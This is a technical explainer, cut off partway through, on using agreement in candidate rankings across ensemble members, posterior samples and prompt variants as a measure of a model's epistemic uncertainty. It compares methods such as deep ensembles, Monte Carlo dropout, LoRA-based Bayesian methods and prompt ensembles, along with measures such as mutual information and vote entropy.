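# Rank stability across posterior and ensemble samples as a signal of epistemic uncertainty

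## Background: rankings, sampled models and two kinds of uncertainty

Rank stability is the degree to which several versions of a model put the same candidate answers in the same order. Researchers use it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from what a model has not learned. If many models that fit the training data about equally well all prefer the same answer, the data were probably enough to determine that preference. They were not enough if the models prefer different answers.

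Take a multiple-choice question: which city is the capital of Scotland? The options are Aberdeen, Dundee, Edinburgh and Glasgow. Each option is a candidate, the general name here for anything a model ranks, whether a class label, a multiple-choice option, the next token of a text (a word or piece of a word) or a complete written answer. The model computes a raw score for every candidate. Suppose the scores are 2.0 for Edinburgh, 1.5 for Glasgow, 0 for Aberdeen and −0.5 for Dundee. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum:

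pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of candidate i. Edinburgh gets a probability of about 0.55, Glasgow 0.33, Aberdeen 0.07 and Dundee 0.05. Softmax keeps the order of the candidates because a higher score always gives a higher probability. Edinburgh's raw score is 0.5 higher than Glasgow's, which makes Edinburgh about 1.65 times as probable.

Evaluators obtain the scores in different ways. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) takes the option letter with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option's text and corrects for length. Most benchmarks then keep only the highest-scoring option. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) keeps the probabilities of all the options, on the grounds that they show the model's degree of preference for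 each one.

### Why one ranking is not enough

The 0.55 is the output of one particular set of weights. The same network would have ended up with different weights if its training had started from other random values or used the examples in another order. Those weights might have ranked Glasgow first, and a single ranking cannot rule that out.

A Rashomon set is a collection of models with nearly equal accuracy. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, describe how such models diverge on individual cases, which is called predictive multiplicity. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as every model whose error is within a chosen distance of a reference model's error. Two models in the set can therefore make the same number of mistakes but on different cases. In the experiments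 of *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), models of similar accuracy that differed because of randomness in training gave conflicting predictions on up to about half of the cases, though some sources of randomness produced much more consistent models than others.

A Rashomon set treats its models as equals. Bayesian statistics weighs them. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights before training, and multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability which that setting gives to the training data:

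p(weights | data) ∝ p(data | weights) × p(weights)

The posterior is a distribution that describes how plausible each setting of the weights is after seeing the data. A Bayesian averages the predictions of all settings, weighting each by its posterior probability. The posterior usually narrows with more data, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that in the limit of infinite data it concentrates and epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

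Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so the usual substitute is an average over a finite number of sampled versions, which this account calls members. A member may be a draw from an approximate posterior, a network in an ensemble (a set of separately trained or adapted models used together), or the same network under another prompt. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, give the simplest method, which is to train M models and take the plain average of their predicted probabilities. How well a few members approximate the posterior depends on how they are made, which the next section covers.

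### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A member's answer can be uncertain in two ways. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself. If the question is "Name a city in Scotland", Edinburgh and Glasgow are both correct, so a well-trained model should divide its probability between them, and more training would not remove the spread. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the question is "What is the capital of Scotland?" and the training data rarely mentioned Scotland, the model may again divide its probability between Edinburgh and Glasgow, but training on a few more documents about Scotland would remove this uncertainty.

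*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) traces "aleatoric" to *alea*, Latin for the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" to *episteme*, Greek for knowledge. It also shows why the line between the two can move. A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, and for that person the uncertainty would be epistemic. The distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either kind depending on the analyst's choice of model class and features.

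Even so, the distinction helps decide what to do next. An ambiguous request is a reason to ask the user what they meant, while a missing fact is a reason to look it up or pass the question to someone else. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a single number combining the two kinds of uncertainty is not enough to choose the right response.

### Temperature and repeated answers

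A language model normally writes by drawing each next token at random from its softmax probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. It works by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one (*Improving Diversity in Language Models*, 2025). At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten it, and as T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top candidate approaches one. In the example, the odds of Edinburgh over Glasgow are 1.65 to 1 at T = 1, about 2.7 to 1 at T = 0.5 and about 1.3 to 1 at T = 2. For a single choice like this one, no positive temperature changes the order of the candidates.

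If this model is asked the capital question a hundred times at T = 1, it will answer Edinburgh about 55 times and Glasgow about 33 times. Every answer comes from the same weights and the same ranking, so the answers should not be treated as a hundred ensemble members that disagree. They give a noisy estimate of one distribution, and someone who could read the probabilities directly would learn nothing more from them. They don't show whether other plausible weights would produce a different distribution.

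Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. They class the variability of one model's answers as aleatoric and use "epistemic" only for doubt about whether that model is the right one to use. They are concerned about a model that returns the same wrong answer on every draw. Its repeated answers show no uncertainty, even though another model of similar quality may confidently give a different answer.

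Variation across repeated answers can still be evidence of ignorance. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the correct protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. This variation plausibly comes from a gap in knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues sampled every answer from one model, varying only the random seed, and the spread predicted many errors. But the spread alone is not enough to distinguish this case from "Name a city in Scotland", which has several correct answers, and they do not try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

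What an experimenter holds fixed therefore matters. In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) ask analysts to state which parts of the process they fix and vary, and say that changing the temperature effectively means using a different language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this choice part of their definition, in which varying the weights probes uncertainty about the model and varying clarifications of the question probes the question's ambiguity.

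When the candidates are written answers, different wordings can have the same meaning, so "Edinburgh" and "The capital of Scotland is Edinburgh" should count as one candidate. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same semantic cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, then use the total probability or the number of answers in each cluster.

### Entropy and mutual information

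The usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, is Shannon entropy:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. It is zero when one candidate has all the probability and largest when all candidates are equally likely, which gives 2 bits for four candidates. The Scottish example has an entropy of about 1.48 bits.

For M members with predictions p₁ to p_M, the entropy of their average prediction splits exactly into two parts:

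H(average of the pₘ) = average of the H(pₘ) + mutual information

The term on the left is the total uncertainty of someone who averages the members' predictions without knowing which member to trust. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the members, which is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if that person learned which member was right. The epistemic part is the difference between the two, called mutual information. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. It is zero when all members predict the same probabilities and grows as their predictions diverge.

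The following cases, calculated for two members and only two candidates, show how the formula behaves.

| Edinburgh, member 1 | Edinburgh, member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Same first choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | tie |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | no |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 | yes |

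Total entropy is the same in the first three rows, although the members agree completely in the first and strongly disagree in the second, so total entropy alone is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty. The last two rows show how mutual information relates to rank stability. In the third, the members rank the cities in opposite orders, yet mutual information is close to zero because both give the cities nearly equal probabilities. In the fourth, they agree on the order, but mutual information is far higher because one gives its top city a much higher probability than the other does. A measure of changes in probability can therefore miss changes in order, and vice versa. A later section covers measures of order.

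Mutual information has other known weaknesses. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that it can stay low when members produce spread-out but distinct predictions, as in the third row. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that it treats the average prediction as the true model and compares each member with it, although there may be no plausible setting of the weights that predicts the average. They instead compare members in pairs. Questions with several correct answers also cause problems, which a later section discusses.

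Large language models present a more basic problem because a deployed model is usually a single set of weights. With one member, the average prediction is that member's own prediction, so the two entropies are equal and mutual information is zero for every question. Lin and colleagues point out that the formula then assigns all the remaining uncertainty to aleatoric noise, even where it reflects missing knowledge. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) adds that mutual information with the full set of parameters has no tractable estimator at the scale of language models, so researchers use small ensembles and other approximations.

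### Testing an uncertainty signal

An uncertainty score needs to be tested on answers that someone has checked for correctness. The most common measure for this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hamidieh and colleagues define it as the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect response has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Across 30 combinations of task and model, Farquhar and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.790 for entropy computed over semantic clusters and 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings.

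AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so a signal can do well even if its values are not meaningful as probabilities. Lin and colleagues warn that AUROC can also make a score look predictive only because it tracks answer length, if long answers are both more often wrong and more often given high uncertainty.

Selective prediction is closer to actual use. The system refuses the questions with the highest uncertainty, and the evaluator measures accuracy on the rest. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Refusing 20 at random would leave accuracy at about 70%. If the 20 most uncertain include 15 of the errors, the remaining 80 contain 65 correct answers and accuracy rises to 81%. Coverage is the share of questions still answered. Evaluators often report accuracy at 80% or 90% coverage, or summarise the whole curve of accuracy against coverage in one number.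 Farquhar and colleagues use the area under the rejection accuracy curve, and note that it is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's initial accuracy.

Both tests measure whether a signal finds errors. They do not establish that the signal is epistemic, since an ambiguous question with only one answer in the key will also produce apparent errors. Predicting instability is also different from predicting error. Ok and colleagues tested 41 language models on 12 benchmarks and presented the options of each question in several orders. The gap in probability between the top two options in the original order predicted whether the answer would change in other orders, with a median AUROC of 0.85. Models that changed their answers less often were also much more accurate. But on some questions, models chose the same wrong option in every order.

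## How the sampled models are produced

Sampled models can differ only in what the experimenter varies, so the sampling method determines which gaps in knowledge an unstable ranking can reveal. For example, five networks trained from different random initial weights may produce different scores on anything the training data left open. If the samples are instead five copies of one network given differently worded instructions, they share every weight, and any differences in their scores come from the wording. The method also determines the amount of computation, which depends mostly on the number of forward passes (runs of a network from the question to the scores).

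### Independently trained networks

The most direct method is to train the same network several times, as Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) did in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. The members of a deep ensemble share an architecture and training data, but they start from different random weights and see the examples in different random orders. The recommended default is five members, which requires five times the training compute and five times as many forward passes, although the members can train in parallel.

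Older ensemble methods often gave each member different data. In bagging, each member trains on N examples drawn with replacement from the original N. The chance that a given example appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.632 when N is large, so each member misses more than a third of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging worsened their results and that random initial weights and random data order gave enough variety.

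*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) offers an explanation based on modes, which are separate regions of weight settings that fit the training data well. Networks trained from different random starts reached different modes and made different predictions. Networks sampled along or around a single training run often had very different weights but made similar predictions, so a large change in the weights need not change the order of the candidates.

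A deep ensemble is not strictly a sample from the posterior. Training may not reach each mode in proportion to its posterior probability, so if four members out of five prefer Edinburgh, the posterior probability of that preference is not necessarily 0.8. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian neural networks. They argued that Bayesian averaging gradually selects the single best model and assumes that the true one is among those considered, whereas an ensemble combines models and can help even when none of them is right. Disagreement within an ensemble cannot reveal errors that all its members share, such as a false statement repeated so often in the training data that every member learns it.

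### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout produces members from a single trained network. During training, it sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, which reduces overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. They run the same input through the network T times, with a new random pattern of zeros each time, and average the outputs. The thinned network that each pattern defines serves as a member. The method needs T forward passes but no further training if the network was trained with dropout.

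Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. In one experiment, they trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested a prediction far outside the period the data covered. The network confidently predicted an absurd value when dropout was switched off. Sampling with dropout on still gave an absurd prediction, but the samples were widely spread, which revealed the network's uncertainty.

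The Bayesian interpretation of dropout is disputed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues objected that a posterior has to depend on the training data, while engineers often set the dropout rate by hand. Doubling the data should narrow a posterior, but a dropout rate fixed at 10% still removes a tenth of the units. They considered it more plausible to interpret dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists later criticisms, including strong sensitivity to the dropout settings and poor agreement with more exact posteriors. If a ranking changes under dropout, the order depends on a small part of the network. Such changes may reflect missing knowledge, but their frequency also depends on the chosen dropout rate.

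### Low-rank adapters and ensembles of them

Few groups can train a large language model five times. Most start from a pre-trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper by freezing each chosen weight matrix W₀ and learning a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is an m × n matrix, B is m × r and A is r × n, where r is a small number called the rank. A compresses the layer's input to r numbers, and B expands them to the size of the output. If W₀ is 4096 × 4096 and the rank is 8, W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 65,536. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, count roughly 6 million adapter parameters for Llama2-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. A starts with random values and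 B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and fine-tuning begins from the unchanged pre-trained model.

Every adapter method randomizes A, B or both, and all members share the same W₀. Disagreement among members can therefore reflect uncertainty about what was learned from the fine-tuning data. It reveals a mistake in the frozen weights only if the adapters happen to change how that mistake affects the model's output.

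*LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) introduced the simplest version, a deep ensemble of adapters. This method trains M adapters separately and averages their predictions. The adapters share one stored copy of the base model, which saves a great deal of memory, but each question still needs M forward passes.

Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, give this ensemble a Bayesian interpretation. Their prior is a Gaussian centred on the pre-trained weights with variance 1/λ. A smaller variance keeps the fine-tuned weights closer to the pre-trained ones and gives the new data less influence. During training, the prior becomes a penalty of (λ/2)‖BA‖² on the size of the correction BA. They treat the ensemble as an approximate posterior with a narrow peak around each member.

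They also argue that adapter ensembles approximate the posterior better than dropout or any other method that explores a single mode. Their evidence comes from earlier work on other networks. The best reference method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, produces nearly exact posterior samples but required too much compute to run on a language model. The conclusion may not fully apply to adapters, which share a frozen base and so may be less diverse than networks trained from scratch.

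### A Gaussian around one fine-tuned model

Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs only one fine-tuned adapter. It estimates how far the adapter's parameters could move before they fitted the data noticeably worse. If the fit worsens quickly in some direction, the data have determined the parameters well in that direction. If it hardly changes, many values remain plausible. The Laplace approximation expresses this as a Gaussian posterior:

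p(θ | data) ≈ N(θ\*, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

θ\* is the fine-tuned adapter parameters, F measures the curvature of the fit around them, λ sets how narrow the prior is, and I is the identity matrix. High curvature gives low variance. For 6 million parameters, F would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with products of smaller matrices.

They do not run a new network for each draw. Near θ\*, they treat the scores as a linear function of the parameters:

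f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ\*) + J(θ − θ\*)

J records how much each candidate's score changes when each parameter changes slightly. If the parameters follow a Gaussian, the scores do too, with mean f(x; θ\*) and covariance Λ = JΣJᵀ. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, gives the same sampling rule, which draws standard normal noise ξ and computes f(x; θ\*) + Lξ, where LLᵀ = Λ. Each member is a list of scores for the candidates. Once Λ is known, extra members take almost no computation, and most of the work is computing J. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports prediction times about 4.4 times those of an ordinary adapter, or 1.9 times when only the output layer's adapter was uncertain.

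The covariance between scores affects how often their ranking changes across draws. Suppose Edinburgh leads Glasgow by 0.5, as in the earlier example, and each score has a standard deviation of 1. If the scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 1.41, and Glasgow leads in about 36% of draws. If their correlation is 0.9, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 0.45 and Glasgow leads in only 13%, although each score is as uncertain as before. Yang and colleagues found that two shortcuts for avoiding sampling did considerably worse, possibly because they ignore covariance.

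Researchers usually judge these methods by expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. In the results that Lin, Guan and colleagues compiled for Llama-2-7B on WinoGrande-S, a small set of commonsense questions, the error was 30.8 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning, 29.5 with dropout, and 7.8 with Laplace-LoRA, which lost about one point of accuracy.

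This is weak evidence about rank stability. Temperature scaling, which rescales one model's probabilities and cannot reorder the candidates, reduced the error to 12.8. A method can therefore greatly improve calibration without identifying any question on which plausible models would rank the candidates differently. Balabanov and Linander also argue that the apparently good calibration of Laplace methods may even indicate a poor approximation of the true posterior. A Gaussian around one solution also cannot represent a different solution elsewhere that fits equally well.

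Jiang and Park (2026), in *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models*, apply the method without training an adapter. They study models that write by filling in masked tokens over several steps, and they centre the Gaussian on the released model, where B is zero. Changing A alone then has no effect on the output, so the data affect only the spread of B, and the prior alone determines the spread of A. Part of the members' disagreement therefore reflects the researchers' choice of λ.

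In the best-calibrated setting on MBPP, a programming benchmark, calibration error over the generated text fell from 29.2 to 16.3 points, and accuracy fell from 57.6% to 56.7%. Evaluation with ten samples on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, took 17 to 22 minutes when one layer was uncertain and 29 to 53 minutes when four were, compared with 13 minutes for the usual method.

### Learning the spread during fine-tuning

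Laplace-LoRA measures uncertainty only after training has settled on one solution. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, argue that this separation gives worse estimates, and they learn the centre and the spread together. Their approach is variational inference, which chooses a convenient family of distributions q and adjusts q to be as close as possible to the posterior. In practice, training minimises

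−E_q[log p(data | W)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

The expectation measures how well weights drawn from q fit the data, and the KL divergence measures how far q is from the prior. Without the KL term, training would tend to shrink the spread of q to zero, because a distribution concentrated on the best-fitting weights has the best average fit.

In BLoB, each entry of A has its own learned mean and standard deviation, while B is an ordinary trained matrix. Wang and colleagues avoided making both matrices random because B starts at zero, and noise in it would make the early outputs fluctuate so much that training would need an impractical number of samples. Keeping B fixed across draws also halves the extra memory.

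This design limits how the members can differ. Each column of the correction BA is a mixture of the columns of B, so with a rank of 8, the 4096 weights in a column can vary in at most eight directions. The members cannot represent uncertainty in any other direction. Every draw of A needs its own forward pass, and Lin, Guan and colleagues found that prediction with four draws took about 6.3 times the computing resources of an ordinary adapter. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of distribution but adds it to already trained adapters.

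Bayesian-LoRA, the method of Lin, Guan and colleagues, makes both A and B random but controls each through a much smaller random matrix, 9 by 9 in their main experiments. It produces each member by drawing the small matrices from a Gaussian and reshaping the draws with a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function, so their distribution need not be Gaussian. It then expands them into A and B, adds some noise, and runs the model with W₀ plus the scaled product BA. If the randomness shrinks to zero, the result is ordinary LoRA. The method adds 0.42 million parameters and about 23% to training time. Prediction takes about 1.5 times as long with two draws and 2.8 times with four.

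Of six commonsense benchmarks, Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five but the lowest calibration error on only two. On WinoGrande-S, its calibration error was 4.9 points, compared with 9.4 for BLoB and 7.8 for Laplace-LoRA. Despite the argument for joint training, BLoB had a higher calibration error than Laplace-LoRA on four of the six benchmarks, though it was more accurate on five.

The results were also mixed on unfamiliar subjects. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions, Bayesian-LoRA had an error of 16.5 on law questions and Laplace-LoRA had 23.9. The order reversed on engineering questions, where Bayesian-LoRA had an error of 20.4 and Laplace-LoRA had 12.8. These results do not justify choosing one adapter method for every task.

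### Sampling over prompts

All of these methods need access to the weights. Users of commercial models often don't have it, but they can change the prompt. *Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Tonolini, Massiah and colleagues, 2024) introduces BayesPE, which runs the model on the same input once for each of several instructions meant to be equivalent, such as different ways of asking whether a review is positive. It then takes a weighted average of the class probabilities.

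The weights come from a small set of labelled examples. Let ℓᵢ be the total log-probability that the model assigns to the correct labels under instruction i. BayesPE chooses weights wᵢ, which add up to one, to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ − Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ

The first sum favours instructions that predict the labels well, and the entropy term favours spreading the weight evenly. The maximum is at wᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), which is Bayes' rule with equal prior probabilities. If two instructions differ by 2 in total log-probability, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Over 50 examples, an average difference of only 0.04 per example produces these weights.

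Tonolini and colleagues ran 100 experiments, testing five models on ten classification tasks with and without worked examples in the prompt. They usually used five instructions and 50 labelled examples. BayesPE reduced calibration error by an average of 32% compared with a single random instruction. Weighting the instructions equally reduced it by 20%, and choosing the best one reduced it by 26%. On a set of film reviews, BayesPE reached 97% accuracy at 80% coverage, while the other methods reached that accuracy only at about 45–55% coverage. BayesPE can overfit when labels are scarce, and on one task it did worse than equal weighting when it had only five labelled examples.

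BayesPE uses a fixed list of instructions, while *Textual Bayes* (Ross, Vouitsis et al., 2025) searches for new ones. It treats the prompt θ as the system's unknown parameter and aims to sample from the posterior over θ. A language model generates prompts from a written description of what a good prompt should contain, and the probability it assigns to a prompt is used as that prompt's prior probability.

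The sampling procedure is a version of Metropolis–Hastings, a standard algorithm for sampling from a distribution known only up to a constant factor:

1. Start with a generic prompt that asks the model to answer the question and think step by step.
2. Ask a language model to criticise the current prompt θ and propose a revision θ′.
3. Compute the acceptance probability, min(1, [g(θ′) q(θ | θ′)] / [g(θ) q(θ′ | θ)]), where g is the prior times the likelihood (the probability that the system gives to the training answers under that prompt) and q(θ′ | θ) is the probability of proposing θ′ from θ.
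4. Move to θ′ with that probability, and otherwise keep θ and count it again.
5. Repeat. Discard the early prompts, which still depend on the starting point, and then keep only one prompt in every few, so that the retained prompts are less alike.

If the proposal probabilities are equal in both directions, the procedure always accepts a prompt with a higher value of g and accepts one with half the current value half of the time. Ordinary prompt optimisation looks for one good prompt, whereas this procedure visits prompts roughly in proportion to their plausibility. It only approximates the posterior because Ross and colleagues estimate the likelihood from batches of examples, let the data count for more than Bayes' rule prescribes, and use open models to estimate probabilities that closed models do not provide.

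They tested the method on 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024), 100 short factual questions (SimpleQA) and 100 questions about scientific papers (QASPER). For each question they generated ten answers and used how often an answer appeared as the measure of confidence in it. They compared the method with repeated answers to the generic prompt.

| Test | Generic prompt | Textual Bayes |
|---|---|---|
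| AIME accuracy | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| QASPER accuracy | 56.5% | 60.9% |
| AIME calibration error | 31.5 | 22.0 |
| SimpleQA calibration error | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| QASPER calibration error | 26.2 | 17.7 |
| AUROC for detecting questions with no supporting text | 75.6% | 77.9% |
| AUROC for detecting questions with random supporting text | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Calibration improves substantially, although rephrasing the question or the system prompt gave slightly lower calibration errors on AIME. Detection of unanswerable questions improves only slightly, and for questions with no supporting text the improvement is within about two standard errors of zero. Repeated answers to one prompt already contained most of that signal. The ten answers vary both because the prompts differ and because the model draws its tokens at random, and a single frequency does not separate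 these two sources of variation.

### Whether prompt disagreement shows ignorance

The main objection to prompt sampling is that it measures sensitivity to wording, not ignorance of the world. A model whose weights firmly associate Scotland's capital with Glasgow may give that answer under every wording, while another model may have learned the right answer but change it because of an awkward instruction. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in its taxonomy. It defines input uncertainty as the variation that arises when the input changes and the weights stay fixed, and it places BayesPE in that category. It classifies deep ensembles, dropout, Laplace-LoRA and BLoB as methods for parameter uncertainty.

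Ross and colleagues instead define the model as the whole system, including the prompt, which they treat as a parameter whose best value is unknown. Data can narrow down the plausible values, so uncertainty about the prompt is epistemic in the usual Bayesian sense.

Tonolini and colleagues argue that a perfect model would respond identically to two instructions that mean the same thing, so any difference must come from a defect in the actual model. They prove that, if the prompts are equivalent in this sense, the expected disagreement between them is a lower bound on the model's expected reducible error. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this equivalence in practice, because they define it in terms of a model with no reducible error.

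The reply holds only when equivalent prompts produce different rankings, which shows that something in the system needs improvement. When they produce the same ranking, the lower bound may be zero even though the error is large. The BayesPE formula also shows that uncertainty about which instruction to use is separate from gaps in the network's knowledge. As the number of labelled examples grows, the formula normally puts most of the weight on one instruction and the disagreement disappears, although the network's own weights have not changed and it has learned no new facts. Prompt sampling is therefore best seen as a test of the system's instructions that sometimes uncovers gaps in its knowledge.

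### The methods compared

Lin, Guan and colleagues measured the prediction times below, which are given as multiples of the time for one ordinary adapter. M is the number of ensemble members.

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost per question | What disagreement can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and data order | Data and architecture | M passes, after M full training runs | Different solutions that fit the data | Errors learned from the common data |
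| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units are set to zero | Trained weights | M passes (4× for four) | Dependence on a few units | Other solutions; results depend on the dropout rate |
| LoRA ensemble | Separately trained A and B | W₀ | M passes (3× for three) | Doubt about what fine-tuning taught | Errors in the frozen weights |
| Laplace-LoRA | Candidate scores, from a Gaussian over A and B | W₀ and the central solution | One linearised prediction (4.4×, or 1.9× for the last layer) | Doubt near one fine-tuned solution | Other solutions |
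| BLoB | A | W₀ and B | M passes (6.3× for four) | Doubt in the directions that B allows | Doubt in all other directions |
| Bayesian-LoRA | A and B, through small random matrices | W₀ | M passes (2.8× for four) | Doubt about the adapter, not limited to a Gaussian | Errors in the frozen weights |
| BayesPE | Instruction, from a weighted list | All network weights | One pass per instruction | Sensitivity to equivalent instructions | False beliefs that hold under every wording |
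| Textual Bayes | Prompt, from an approximate posterior | All network weights | One or more written answers per prompt, after a search for prompts | Doubt about how to instruct the system | False beliefs that hold under every prompt |

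## How rank stability is measured

Every method in the previous section produces a score from each of M members for each of n candidates. Researchers can reduce these scores to a single number in many ways, and two such measures can support opposite conclusions about the same question. Some measures depend only on each member's top-ranked candidate, some on the whole ranking, and some on the probabilities.

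Suppose that five members give three candidates these probabilities:

| Member | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.18 | B, A, C |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | A, B, C |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.22 | B, A, C |

Three members put A first and two put B first, by a margin of only 0.02. C is always last.

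### The first choice

Top-1 agreement is the share of members whose first choice is the most common first choice. If v(c) is the number of members that rank candidate c first,

top-1 agreement = maxᶜ v(c) / M

In the example, this share is 3/5, or 0.6. The variation ratio is one minus the share, or 0.4. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) uses the term in this sense, for disagreement among the classes a network predicts over repeated passes.

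*Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (2017) defines the variation ratio differently, as one minus the highest probability in the members' average prediction. In the example, the average prediction is (0.456, 0.344, 0.200), so the ratio is 0.544. The two versions can differ greatly. If every member gives A 0.51 and B 0.49, the vote-based version is zero and the probability-based version is 0.49. The probability-based version therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty, and readers comparing published figures need to check which version was used.

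Top-1 agreement does not depend on how the remaining votes are divided. It is 0.6 when the other 40% of members all choose B, and also when they split evenly among four other candidates. The entropy of the first choice, or vote entropy, separates these cases:

vote entropy = −Σᶜ (v(c)/M) log₂ (v(c)/M)

Vote entropy is 0.97 bits in the two-way split and 1.77 bits in the five-way split. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011) uses it to choose which examples a person should label next. The paper divides it by the logarithm of M or n, whichever is smaller, so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale the worked example scores 0.61.

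They illustrate the measure with a machine that flips coloured coins. The task is to predict heads or tails for each colour. Four members drawn from the posterior each estimate every colour's probability of heads. The last column gives the mutual information, calculated from the same estimates.

| Coin | Estimated probability of heads | Vote entropy (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
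|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Predictions for the red coin will often be wrong, because the coin is nearly fair. But every ensemble member predicts heads, so further flips are unlikely to change the prediction. Further flips of the blue coin could well change its prediction, since its plausible probabilities lie on both sides of one half. Vote entropy is highest for the blue coin, while mutual information is highest for the green coin, whose estimates are furthest apart.

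Vote entropy and top-1 agreement ignore margins, so a member that ranks B first by 0.501 to 0.499 counts as much as one that does so by 0.99 to 0.01. Both also count members as separate votes, even when they are near-copies. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) warns that duplicate models can inflate vote entropy. For example, if four members rank A first and one ranks B first, vote entropy is 0.72 bits. Adding two near-copies of the member that ranks B first raises it to 0.99 bits without adding new evidence. Adding copies of a member that ranks A first would lower it.

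### The order of two candidates

The order probability of a over b is the probability that a randomly drawn member ranks a above b. The simplest estimate is a count over the available members:

π(a, b) = (number of members with a above b) / M

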